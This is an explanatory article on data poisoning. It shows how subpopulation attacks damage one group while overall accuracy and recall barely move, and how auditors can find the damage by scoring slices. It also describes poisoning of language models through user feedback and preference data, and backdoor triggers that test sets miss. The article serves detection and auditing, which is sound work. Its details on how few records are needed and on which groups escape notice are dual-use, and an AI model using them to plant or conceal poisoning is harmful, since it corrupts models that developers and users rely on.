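# How overall accuracy and recall hide poisoned groups in training data, and how to audit data slice by slice

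## Poisoned records, slices and the scores developers watch

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training records so that the trained model misbehaves. A record is one training example, such as an image with its label, a file marked malicious or harmless, or an instruction paired with the response a language model should give. Researchers have known of such attacks since at least 2006, when one team corrupted a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Early attacks damaged a model for everyone who used it. Later research turned to attacks that make a model fail on one group of inputs, such as a single malware family, while it still works on the rest. A developer who watches only an overall score may never notice this kind of failure.

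### How a classifier learns, and how developers score it

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Its training set consists of records (x, y), where x describes an input and y is its label. For every input, the model outputs a probability for each class. A loss function measures the gap between those probabilities and the label, and training lowers the average loss over all the records. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, takes a random batch of records, computes which small change to the model's internal numbers (its parameters) would lower the loss on that batch fastest, makes the change and moves to the next batch. Most training runs pass through the whole set several times.

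This procedure does not separate true labels from false ones. If an attacker adds a set of poisoned records D_p to the clean training set D, it lowers the combined loss on D and D_p, which includes the loss on the false labels.

To find out how well the model has learned, the developer runs it on test examples that it did not see in training and counts the outcomes. Take an invented malware detector and a test set of 10,000 files, 1,000 of them malicious:

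| | Model flags the file | Model passes the file |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious file | 950 true positives (TP) | 50 false negatives (FN) |
| Harmless file | 90 false positives (FP) | 8,910 true negatives (TN) |

Accuracy is the share of all test examples that the model classifies correctly, (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), here 9,860 out of 10,000 or 98.6%. Recall is the share of actual positives that the model finds, TP / (TP + FN), here 950 out of 1,000 or 95%. Precision is the share of the model's alarms that are correct, TP / (TP + FP), here 950 out of 1,040 or about 91%. All three change when the developer moves the threshold, the probability at which the model raises an alarm.

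Accuracy is often the default score. In its online course material, Google warns against relying on it when one class is rare, because a model that never raises an alarm scores 99% if only 1% of examples are positive. Developers of detectors therefore watch recall as well. But recall is also a single number, calculated over all the malicious files. It would be 95% whether the 50 missed files in the table were scattered over a hundred malware families or were every file of one family.

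### How outsiders get records in

Most large training sets contain material from people the developer has never met, and web pages are the most open route for it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, demonstrated two ways to poison data taken from the web. One uses expired domain names. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. Some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one can choose the images that later users download from it, but not the captions. They put the price of controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, a widely used set of images and captions, at $60. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets, depending on the dataset.

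Their other attack targets periodic snapshots of sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's editors revert vandalism within minutes on average, but the official snapshot procedure copies articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article just before its turn, and the false text stays in the snapshot even after editors correct the live page.

Those prices are based on domain listings from August 2022, and the maintainers of six of the ten datasets have since adopted integrity checks, which compare a fingerprint of each downloaded file with that of the original. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote. Attempts have since become public, including Poison Fountain, a campaign that Futurism described in January 2026. It gives website owners links to poisoned data to hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect.

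Attackers can also poison training data through user feedback. Companies that run chatbots periodically retrain them on ratings from paid annotators and ordinary users. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a few hundred malicious interactions by a user with no special access could plant false claims and insecure coding habits in a small language model. To measure the largest effect such training could have, they also put poisoned records directly into a set of 2,000 records, making up a tenth of the set. The model then chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials, while its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 63.2% to 62.9%.

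Contractors who label data can poison it more directly, since they write the labels themselves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that an attacker who controls labels needs no subtle method, because several mislabeled records will teach the model the wrong answer. Outsiders can sometimes introduce false labels too. Developers of malware detectors often take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus engines. In *Trust under siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) embedded small malicious patterns in harmless Android apps, so that the engines marked the apps as malware and the false labels went into the shared data.

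A developer who downloads a shared dataset inherits whatever its contributors put in it. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied public collections of preference pairs, which developers commonly reuse to train language models. Each pair marks one of two responses as the better. Poisoned pairs amounting to 1–5% of the original dataset were enough to make a model mention a chosen entity in a chosen tone, favourable or hostile. The NSA (2025), with other US agencies and Australian partners, wrote guidance for organisations that use AI. It lists three main areas of data security risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, which does not require an attacker.

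Few attacks on working systems have been recorded. NIST lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in less than a day in 2016, and several campaigns in which spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter. In the third case, which comes closest to an attack on one group, someone submitted similar but not identical samples of a single ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, and that family was then misclassified. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the samples all had the same compile time, and investigators traced them to a tool that rewrites a program's code into mutant variants. Some variants would not run but still counted as members of the family. NIST doesn't report how many real samples a detector then got wrong, so the case is better evidence that outsiders can add to one family's records than of the harm that follows. In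 all three cases, the attackers relied on systems that kept learning from new data after release.

### Four kinds of poisoning

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) classifies attacks by which inputs the attacker wants the model to fail on and which the attacker wants it to keep handling correctly. The paper takes three kinds of attack from earlier research and adds a fourth.

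| Kind | Inputs on which the model fails | Inputs the attacker tries to spare | Must the attacker alter inputs when the model is in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability attack | All | None | No |
| Targeted attack | A few known in advance | All others | No |
| Backdoor | Any that carry the trigger | All without the trigger | Yes |
| Subpopulation attack | One natural group, including members the attacker never saw | All outside the group | No |

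In an availability attack, the attacker tries to make the model useless. In an early case, researchers trained a spam filter on "spam" messages stuffed with words from ordinary mail, and the filter began to block legitimate messages. According to NIST, developers can usually detect such an attack by monitoring accuracy, precision, recall and similar scores, because it lowers them substantially.

The other three leave the overall scores mostly unchanged. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks particular inputs in advance, perhaps a single photograph, and makes the model misclassify them. In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the model to associate a pattern, called the trigger, with a chosen class. The first backdoor in an image classifier, from 2017, used a small patch in the picture, and later researchers used sunglasses and earrings to fool face recognition. The model behaves normally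 when the trigger is absent, so testing it on ordinary inputs doesn't reveal the backdoor.

A subpopulation attack needs no trigger and no list of victims. The model gets ordinary members of the targeted group wrong, no matter who submits them. This makes the attack easier to carry out than a backdoor, because the attacker has nothing left to do once the poisoned records are in the training data. Since natural inputs cause the failure, an ordinary test set can reveal it if the set contains enough members of the group and somebody scores them separately.

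Sources classify subpopulation attacks differently. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) follows Jagielski and colleagues in placing them between availability and targeted attacks. NIST and the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) classify them as targeted poisoning. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) has only two categories, indiscriminate and targeted, and gives backdoors as its example of the second. These schemes differ mostly in labelling, but the difference can mislead someone reading an audit. A statement that a team "tested for targeted poisoning" may mean that the team tried a handful of chosen inputs and never scored a group.

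### Marking the group and measuring the damage

A subpopulation is a group of naturally occurring inputs that resemble one another. Jagielski and colleagues define it more formally as a subset of the possible inputs that lie close together under some measure of distance. The attacker chooses a filter function F to define the group, which returns 1 for its members and 0 for all other inputs.

Jagielski and colleagues build such rules in two ways. The first uses annotations. For example, in a set of face photographs used to train a gender classifier, F might return 1 for every face with a particular combination of recorded age and race. In the second, which needs no annotations, the attacker runs inputs through a trained neural network, clusters the network's internal representations of them, and picks one cluster as the target. A group found this way may not correspond to any column in the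 developer's metadata.

The assumed attacker is fairly weak. This attacker can add records but cannot change or remove existing ones, and has never seen the training set, working instead from a separate collection of similar data. In the simplest attack, label flipping, the attacker takes examples from that collection for which F returns 1, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the training data.

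The poisoning rate, α, is the number of poisoned records divided by m, the number of clean training records in the attacked subpopulation, so the attacker adds αm records. If a malware family has 200 clean records in a training set of 50,000, a rate of α = 0.5 means 100 poisoned records, or about 0.2% of the whole set. Other papers use different denominators. The 0.01% reported by Carlini and colleagues is a share of an entire dataset, and Hillel and colleagues divide by the number of all ordinary records. Comparing rates across papers therefore requires checking the denominators first.

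Jagielski and colleagues measure the attack's effect by two differences in error rate. The model h is trained on the clean records D, and h_p is trained on D plus the poisoned records D_p. For an input x with true label y, F(x) = 1 means that x belongs to the group, and F(x) = 0 means that it doesn't. Pr(h(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1) is then the probability that the clean model gives a wrong answer on an input from the group.

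$$\text{Target damage} = \Pr\big(h_p(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 1\big) - \Pr\big(h(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 1\big)$$

$$\text{Collateral damage} = \Pr\big(h_p(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 0\big) - \Pr\big(h(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 0\big)$$

Target damage is the poisoned model's error rate on the group minus the clean model's error rate on the same group. Collateral damage is the same difference for everything outside the group. Suppose the clean model gets 6% of the group wrong and the poisoned model 56%, while the error rate elsewhere rises from 4.0% to 4.1%. Target damage is then 50 percentage points and collateral damage is 0.1 percentage points. The attacker wants large target damage and close to zero collateral damage, using few poisoned records.

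The filter function F can also describe three of the four kinds of attack. The attack is targeted if F selects a single input, and it is an availability attack if F selects every input. F doesn't cover backdoor attacks, because they affect altered inputs.

Jagielski and colleagues compute both numbers on test examples that neither the model nor the attacker has seen. The damage therefore has to carry over to new members of the group, which would matter for a detector that receives new samples every day. Their target damage counts any wrong answer, but a small change to the formula would make it count only the error a particular attacker wants, such as malware classified as harmless.

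An auditor can seldom calculate either number, because both require the clean model h. Researchers have h because they planted the poison themselves. A developer with poisoned data has only the poisoned model, and must compare a group's error rate with something else, such as the error rate of an earlier version of the model or of comparable groups.

### Testing the model and checking the records

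A subpopulation has no fixed list of members, since it includes samples that nobody has written yet. An auditor can instead work with a slice, which is the subset of a dataset that a stated rule selects, such as all test files with a certain family name. The rule plays the same role for the auditor as F does for the attacker, but the two may select different samples. If the attacker targeted only the members of a family that install themselves in one unusual way, a slice of the whole family will also include files the attack didn't affect, so results on that slice will understate the harm.

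Auditors use slices in two ways. In slice-based evaluation, they run the trained model on test examples and calculate accuracy, recall or another score for each slice. They don't need access to the training data to do this. In data auditing, they check the labels and sources of the training records group by group, and can do so before anyone has trained a model.

Neither model evaluation nor data auditing can replace the other. If evaluation finds 40% recall on a malware family, the cause could be poison, too few training records, or a family that is simply hard to recognise. If data auditing finds 100 files of the family labelled "harmless", those labels are wrong, but developers still need to test whether they cause the model to fail.

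Slice-based evaluation also depends on where the test labels come from. If a developer splits one downloaded collection into training and test sets, both may contain poisoned records. If the model has learned to classify the attacked family as harmless, its predictions will match the false labels in the test set, and the slice will score better than it should. The auditor therefore needs a trusted test set whose examples and labels came through a route the attacker could not reach, such as files that the developer's own analysts collected and examined. A fresh download of VirusTotal verdicts would not qualify.

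## Why overall accuracy and recall barely move

Even on a trusted test set, overall accuracy and recall can hide a group that the model has stopped recognising. Both scores are averages, so each group affects them only in proportion to its size. If an attacker picks a small enough group, the model can fail on nearly all of it while the overall scores drop by no more than they might vary anyway.

### Overall scores as weighted averages

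Divide a test set of n examples into slices so that each example belongs to exactly one. For malware, the slices might be the families, plus one slice for all the harmless files. Slice k contains n_k examples, and the model classifies c_k of them correctly. Overall accuracy is the total number of correct answers divided by n, which equals a weighted average of the accuracies on the slices:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\sum_k c_k}{n} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\cdot\frac{c_k}{n_k} = \sum_k p_k\,a_k$$

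Here p_k is the slice's share of the test set and a_k is the accuracy on it. Recall has the same form, except that only the positives count. If q_k is the slice's share of all positives and r_k is the recall on it, then

$$\text{Recall} = \sum_k q_k\,r_k$$

The harmless files have a q of zero, so they drop out of recall.

Now use just two slices: the attacked group, with share p, and everything else, with share 1 − p. A rise in error is an equal fall in accuracy, so weighting the target damage T and collateral damage C of Jagielski and colleagues by these shares gives the overall fall:

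$$\text{Fall in accuracy} = p\,T + (1-p)\,C$$

For recall, q replaces p, and T and C count errors on positives only. A careful attacker keeps C close to zero, so accuracy drops by about pT. Since T cannot exceed 100 percentage points, such an attack can lower accuracy by at most the group's share of the test set. If the group makes up 0.1% of the examples, accuracy falls by at most 0.1 points, even if the model gets every member wrong.

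### A family of 20 files among 20,000

Suppose a developer tests a malware detector on 20,000 files, of which 2,000 are malicious, and 20 of the malicious files belong to one family. (The figures are invented.) The detector finds 1,900 of the malicious files, including 19 of the family's 20, and raises 180 false alarms. An attacker then poisons the training data, the developer retrains, and the new detector finds only 4 of the family's 20 files. Its results on all the other files stay the same.

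| Score | Before | After | Fall (points) | Sampling error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 98.60% | 98.525% | 0.075 | 0.08 |
| Overall recall | 95.0% | 94.25% | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Recall on the family | 95% (19 of 20) | 20% (4 of 20) | 75 | 4.9 |

The drops in overall accuracy and recall match the formula. The family makes up 0.1% of all files and 1% of malicious files, target damage is 75 points, and collateral damage is zero.

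The last column is the standard error of the score before poisoning, √(s(1 − s)/n) for a score s on n examples. It estimates how much the score would typically vary between test sets of the same size drawn from the same source. Accuracy falls by slightly less than one standard error, and recall by about one and a half. Neither fall would worry a developer who is used to scores changing between releases. A small improvement elsewhere could cancel the fall in accuracy. If the retrained detector raised 165 false alarms instead of 180, its accuracy would be exactly 98.60% again.

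Recall on the family is a different matter. If the detector still found 95% of such files, and each file were an independent draw, the probability of finding 4 or fewer out of 20 would be

$$\sum_{i=0}^{4}\binom{20}{i}\,0.95^{\,i}\,0.05^{\,20-i} \approx 6\times10^{-18}$$

Even an auditor who tested a million families would not expect to see this happen once by chance. The true probability is higher than the formula gives, because files of one family resemble one another and a detector tends to miss several together. Even so, 4 out of 20 is very strong evidence that the detector no longer handles the family as it did before, though it does not show that an attack was the cause.

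### Comparing two models on one test set

The standard errors in the table estimate how much each score would vary from one randomly drawn test set to another. If the developer tested the two detectors on separate sets, the difference between their scores would include the variation from both. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* gives the standard error of that difference as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is about 0.71 points for recall here.

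However, developers usually run the old and new models on the same files, which makes the comparison paired. A test set with many difficult files lowers both scores, so most of the random variation from the choice of files cancels out. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) calculates the paired standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the per-question differences between the two models' scores by √N, where N is the number of questions. If the 15 lost detections are the only changes among the 2,000 malicious files, the standard error is about 0.19 points. The fall of 0.75 points is about four times that, so the attack looks easy to detect.

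In practice, retraining changes other predictions too. Training starts from random parameters and takes the records in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Researchers call the resulting disagreement on individual test examples churn. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) points out that many models can have nearly the same accuracy and still disagree on individual examples.

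In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. He varied only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. He also cites earlier findings that two such runs disagree on about as many examples as either gets wrong.

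If that held for the malware detector, two clean runs would disagree on about 280 of the 20,000 files. The net difference in correct answers would have a standard deviation of √280, or about 17 files, which is more than the 15 extra errors the attack causes. Among the malicious files, the same rule gives 100 disagreements and a typical net difference of 10 files, or 0.5 points of recall. These figures are rough because the rule comes from image classifiers, but they suggest that pairing helps much less when each model comes from a new training run.

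Reusing the seed may not remove this noise. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends giving both models the same seeds where possible, which can reduce the variance of the difference between them. But Jordan, repeating an earlier experiment, found that changing a single bit of the starting parameters could cause as much disagreement as changing the seed, though the effect depended on the length of training. Adding poisoned records also changes the training batches, even with the same seed.

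Language models have the same problem. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that training runs differing only in the seed varied by roughly twice the error bar developers usually quote. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that noise from the models' varying predictions typically exceeded noise from the choice of questions.

The poisoned detector differs from a cleanly retrained one in where its predictions changed. In Jordan's longest training runs, whether a run got one image wrong was almost independent of whether it got another wrong. Retraining noise of this kind would scatter both gains and losses over the whole test set, so it does not explain fifteen losses and no gains among 20 files of one family. However, the errors were no longer independent when the test data came from a different distribution than the training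 data, which is common in malware detection because new samples keep appearing. A developer with enough time and compute should therefore retrain a few times on data known to be clean and record how much each family's recall normally varies.

### Test sets that conceal the damage

So far, the test set has contained the damaged group, with correct labels. Neither is guaranteed.

When the developer splits a poisoned collection into training and test sets, false test labels can raise a slice's score well above the detector's true accuracy. Suppose the attacker added as many poisoned files as the family has clean ones (α = 1), all labelled "harmless". About 20 of 40 test files from the family will then have the false label. A poisoned detector that passes 80% of the family as harmless matches 4 of the 20 true labels and 16 of the 20 false ones. Its measured accuracy on the slice is 50%, although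 it is right about only 20% of the files. The 4 mislabelled files it correctly flags count as false alarms.

Recall on this slice would still be 20%, because recall ignores every file labeled "harmless". But this helps only while some of the family's files keep their true labels. If a corrupted source of antivirus verdicts labels the whole family "harmless", the test set contains no positives from that family, so recall excludes the family entirely.

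Scoring a model on its own training records is less informative still. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) notes that deep networks usually fit their training data well or almost perfectly, so errors there reveal little about how a model handles new inputs. A network that has fitted poisoned records predicts their false labels, and the score counts those predictions as correct. Jagielski and colleagues avoid both problems in their experiments by splitting each dataset first and adding poison only to the training part. A developer who receives already poisoned data cannot do this.

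A rare group may also be missing from the test set. If a family accounts for one file in 10,000 and the developer draws 5,000 test files at random, there is a 61% chance that none of them belong to the family (0.9999 to the power of 5,000). The family's share p is then zero, so damage to the model's accuracy on that family cannot change the score. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises evaluators to label relevant subsets of the test set for similar reasons, which requires metadata that identifies them.

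Even when the test set includes the poisoned group, the group's share of the test set may differ from its share of the inputs the model receives in use. An attacker who has taught a detector to let one malware family through has a reason to send more of it. If the family in the example grew from 1% to 20% of incoming malware, the poisoned detector's overall recall would be 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 95% = 80%, compared with 94.25% in the test.

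Even a large test set with perfect labels won't reveal a backdoor, because ordinary test inputs don't contain the trigger. In the formula, the share p of inputs with the trigger is zero, so pT is zero however large T is. Slicing the test set more finely doesn't help, because no slice contains the trigger.

An exception is a trigger that can occur naturally, such as the light reflections or particular faces used in earlier backdoors that Jagielski and colleagues mention. A test set might include a few such pictures by chance, and a slice of them could reveal the problem if somebody thought to define it. Otherwise, testers have to insert possible triggers into test inputs or look for the pattern in the training records. A test set split from the poisoned collection will contain some triggers, but those records also have the attacker's labels, so a model that learned the backdoor scores well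 on them.

### Why scores for each class do not help

Developers often report recall for each class, or the macro-average of those figures, which weights every class equally. Both keep good results on a large class from masking failure on a small one, but they don't separate a damaged group from the rest of its own class.

The malware example has two classes. Recall on the malicious class is the same as overall recall, which fell from 95.0% to 94.25%. The detector correctly passed 99.0% of the harmless files both before and after the attack, so the macro-average fell from 97.0% to 96.625%, or 0.375 points. The family's weight is 0.5% in the macro-average, compared with 0.1% in accuracy and 1% in overall recall.

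Hazy Research (2020), a Stanford University group, notes that in many real tasks each labelled class is a broad category containing several distinct subclasses. If every malware family were its own class, per-class scores would reveal the drop in the attacked family. The macro-average could still hide it, because with 100 equally weighted families, a 75-point fall in one would lower the average by 0.75 points.

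### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

Averages hide groups on which a model performs poorly, even when nobody has attacked the data. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examines models trained on broad labels such as "fracture" or "abnormal". It uses the term "hidden stratification" for data with unrecognised subsets that may affect a model's training, its measured performance and patient outcomes.

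They looked for such subsets in three ways. Where possible, an expert drew up a fuller list of subclasses in advance and labelled the test images with them. For chest X-rays, a radiologist looked through the model's mistakes for patterns. They also tried clustering, in which an algorithm groups similar images and compares the error rates of the groups.

Some of their results use AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

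| Task | Measure | All positives | Weakest group reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Recall | 98.1% | 90.0%, subtle fractures |
| Abnormal bones and joints | AUC | 0.91 | 0.76, degenerative joint disease |
| Collapsed lung | AUC | 0.87 | 0.77, patients without a chest drain |

The hip fracture study gives recall for four fracture sites, which cover 598 of the 643 fractures. Recall was only 91.1% at the cervical site, but that group was small. The average across all four sites, weighted by their fracture counts, is 98.1%, the same as the overall recall.

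The collapsed lung result matters most for patients. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, and 80% of the positive test images showed one. The model's AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for untreated patients, whose condition can be life-threatening. Its positive predictions were correct 90% of the time when a drain was present and 60% of the time when it was not. The published figures are slightly inconsistent. If both groups were measured against the same negatives, the average of the two AUCs, weighted by the groups' 80% and 20% shares, should be about 0.91, but the published overall AUC is 0.87. This discrepancy hardly affects the finding because the gap between the groups is large.

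Wrong labels seem to have contributed to the result for bones and joints. A radiologist who reviewed the dataset found that the original labels marked only 60% of degenerative joint disease cases as abnormal, compared with 92% of fractures. The errors were concentrated in one group, as an attacker's would be, although nobody had planted them.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested such errors on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses of equal size. They trained a model on only the broad labels. When they gave 25% of the mountain photographs random wrong labels, accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%, and accuracy on the broad class fell from 87% to 82%. Mountains make up a fifth of that class, so their 17-point fall accounts for 3.4 of the 5 points. Mountains are only 1% of the whole dataset, so the same fall lowers overall accuracy by 0.17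 points. An attacker would normally use a single wrong label rather than random ones, so this experiment resembles an accident more than a deliberate attack.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in a larger dataset when they used clustering to search for weak groups in a skin cancer classifier (*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*). One group contained 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, and the model classified only 5% of them correctly. Those 738 images were about 1% of the test set, so misclassifying nearly all of them added only about one percentage point to the overall error rate.

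*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on chest X-rays, examined a model that detects an enlarged heart. The model's overall accuracy on 22,281 test images was 87%. Groups based on recorded details such as age, race and the direction of the X-ray had accuracies of roughly 80% to 94% and recall of 39% to 60%. The 15 groups found by clustering had accuracies of 61% to 92% and recall of 10% to 98%.

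Some of that wider range comes from the clustering method, which used the model's own predictions as well as the images and so tended to put images with a positive prediction together. In the group with 98% recall, for example, the model reported an enlarged heart in nearly every image and correctly cleared only 2% of the healthy patients. Accuracy was also affected by how common the condition was, which ranged from 8% of one group to 61% of another. But some gaps are hard to dismiss. In a group associated with men of high body mass index, the model found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts, though its overall accuracy was 89%, slightly better than the average for all patients.

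Slicing data by recorded attributes doesn't always reveal why a model fails. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that it misses failures caused by properties of the image signal that nobody logged. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also notes that clinically relevant failures don't always match the metadata most readily available to developers. Slicing can still reveal a great deal when the relevant attribute is recorded. In mammography, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that classifiers were more likely to miss architectural distortion, an abnormality in the structure of breast tissue, even after accounting for breast density, race and age.

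## How few records it takes, and which groups are easiest to damage

The weak groups in those medical studies arose without an attacker. Jagielski and colleagues measured how much harm an attacker could do to a group. In their worst case, adding about 126 mislabelled photographs to a training set of 25,000 raised an image classifier's error rate on one group by 74 percentage points. Other groups suffered far less, and later researchers have tried to find out why.

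### Attacks on four datasets

Jagielski and colleagues used four public datasets. They trained models on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that Jordan also used. They used 7,000 photographs of faces from UTKFace to train models to predict gender, and 12,500 film reviews from IMDB to train models to classify reviews as positive or negative. The fourth dataset, UCI Adult, contains US census records, which they used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

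Each annotated group in the census data consisted of records with the same education, race and gender, and each one in the face data consisted of records with the same race and age band. The clustered groups came from dividing each dataset into 100 clusters. The groups were attacked by label flipping, at poisoning rates (α) of 0.5, 1 and 2.

For three of the datasets, they compared a small model with a large one. For faces and reviews, both models used the same pretrained network, but they trained only the last part of it in the small model. The small face model had about 8,000 trainable parameters, and the large one had 134 million.

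The table shows their results for clustered groups at α = 1, when a group has as many poisoned records as clean ones. Accuracy is in per cent and damage in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy before the attack | Target damage, worst group | Target damage, mean of ten worst | Collateral damage, mean of five worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, small | 80.3 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 1.4 |
| Photographs, large | 86.3 | 73.8 | 51.8 | 1.3 |
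| Faces, small | 84.6 | 22.2 | 12.8 | 0.3 |
| Faces, large | 96.3 | 50.0 | 32.9 | 2.9 |
| Reviews, small | 88.9 | 4.9 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Reviews, large | 91.3 | 20.4 | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| Census | 83.7 | 37.5 | 24.0 | 1.4 |

In the large photograph model, the ten worst-hit of about 100 groups lost more than 50 points on average, so the worst result was not an isolated case. Jagielski and colleagues do not report an average over all the groups. These figures show what an attacker can achieve by picking the group well, and a typical group probably loses less.

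False labels can damage a group even when true labels outnumber them. At α = 0.5, each group had two true labels for every false one, but the worst group still lost 42.6 points in the large photograph model and 28.6 in the large face model.

The small review model was the hardest to damage. None of the groups tested lost more than 5 points until α reached 2, meaning two false reviews for each real one in the group, when one group lost 20.3. The fully trained version of the same network lost up to 50.6 points at α = 2. An attack of that size is also easier to notice, because a group has roughly 129 real reviews and the false ones come to about 2% of the training set.

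Annotated groups usually lost less accuracy than clusters. At α = 1, the ten worst annotated groups in the census data lost an average of 14.8 points, while the ten worst clusters lost 24.0. Some annotated groups still lost a lot of accuracy. At α = 2, the census model's accuracy on Black women with a high school education fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. The small face model's accuracy on Latino and Middle Eastern people in one age band fell from 100% to 60%, and accuracy on white people aged 30 to 45 fell by 15.2 points. The face model received only pixels, not records of race or age, so removing demographic columns from a model's inputs does not protect the people those columns describe.

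### How far to trust the counts

Jagielski and colleagues say in their introduction that 126 poisoned records caused the 74-point loss, but their results table lists a group size of 144. They don't explain the difference. It is probably because the table averages group sizes over the three poisoning rates, and the worst-hit group can differ between rates. At α = 1 the attacker adds one poisoned record for each clean record in the group, so the group that lost 74 points at that rate probably had 126 clean records. Either number is between 0.5% and 0.6% of the training set.

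The census figure is less certain. Jagielski and colleagues report that 48 poisoned records caused 66.7 points of damage at α = 2. But 48 is also the average group size in their table, and at α = 2 a group of that size would receive about 97 poisoned records. The paper's counts for faces scale with α, with 38 poisoned records at α = 1 and 19 at α = 0.5. The 50-point result for faces also fits its count of 29 records, since α was 1. The census result is therefore safer to quote as "between about 50 and 100 records".

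Some of these groups also seem to have had very few test examples. The worst census clusters lost 33.3, 37.5 and 66.7 points at the three rates, which match one third, three eighths and two thirds. The Latino and Middle Eastern group lost 40 points at every rate, as it would if the model got two out of five faces wrong. With so few examples, any single group's result is imprecise, so the averages over ten groups are better evidence.

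The attacks in these experiments also did more damage because the attacker knew what kind of network the developer would train. When Jagielski and colleagues formed the photograph clusters with a different network, the worst-hit group lost about 16 points instead of 74.

### What overall accuracy would have shown

Overall accuracy would have fallen by more than the targeted group's losses alone account for, because the attacks also caused some errors elsewhere. An average cluster makes up 1% of the photographs, so a 74-point loss there lowers overall accuracy by 0.74 points. The group that actually lost 74 points was about half that size, so it would account for roughly 0.4 points. Collateral damage, the accuracy lost on the other 99% of the data, averaged 1.3 points, which brings the total drop to between 1.7 and 2 points.

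Anyone with a clean model to compare can see a fall of that size. When Jordan repeatedly trained a different network on the same photographs, accuracy typically varied by only 0.15 points between runs. But a developer who has only the poisoned model sees an accuracy of about 84.5% and has no reason to expect 86.3%. Even a developer who noticed the fall would not learn from it which group was attacked, because most of the fall comes from outside that group.

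The attacks on review data were harder to notice, because accuracy outside the attacked groups fell by an average of only half a point in the large model and rose slightly in the small one.

### Why similar groups differ

*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, University of Virginia, 2023) examines which properties make a group vulnerable. The researchers counted how many poisoned records it took to make a model misclassify half of a group, then divided that count by the size of the clean training set to get a difficulty score. All their models were linear, meaning a single straight boundary separates the two classes. They attacked 12,317 groups in artificial two-dimensional data and 2,736 groups in UCI Adult defined by up to three attributes, such as occupation and education.

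The number of poisoned records needed to damage a group varied widely. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an interactive article by the same team, describes two census groups that the clean model classified perfectly. Making the model fail on half of the group took 1,490 poisoned records for people who had never married, but only 281 for divorced craft and repair workers. Even very similar groups differed. Female clerical workers who lived outside a family took roughly 1,100 records (a difficulty score of 0.07), while those listed as unmarried took roughly 310 (a score of 0.02), although the two groups were similar in size and the clean model made no mistakes on either.

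Rose and colleagues found no strong link between difficulty and a group's size, the clean model's accuracy on it, or the clean model's loss on it. What did predict difficulty was a quantity they call the model loss difference:

$$\text{Loss difference} = L(h_t; D) - L(h; D)$$

Here L is the loss on the clean training records D, and h is the clean model. Among the models the researchers generated that misclassify at least half of the group, h_t is the one with the lowest loss on D. A small difference in loss between h_t and h means that a model can get this group wrong and still do well on nearly everything else. The attacker then needs few records, because little of the clean data counteracts the poisoned records.

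In two-dimensional data, a group at the edge of its class is easier to damage because the decision boundary can tilt to misclassify it without affecting many other points. Any boundary that misclassifies a group in the middle also misclassifies its neighbours, whose correct labels make training less likely to produce that boundary. Damaging one central group took more than 800 poisoned records.

How easily a group can be damaged also depends on the dataset. Where the two classes overlapped so much that even a model trained on clean data did badly, nearly every group was easy to damage. In one such dataset, damaging the hardest group took 70 poisoned records for 2,000 clean ones, or 3.5%. In a dataset with well-separated classes, this figure ranged from just over 5% to just under 36%.

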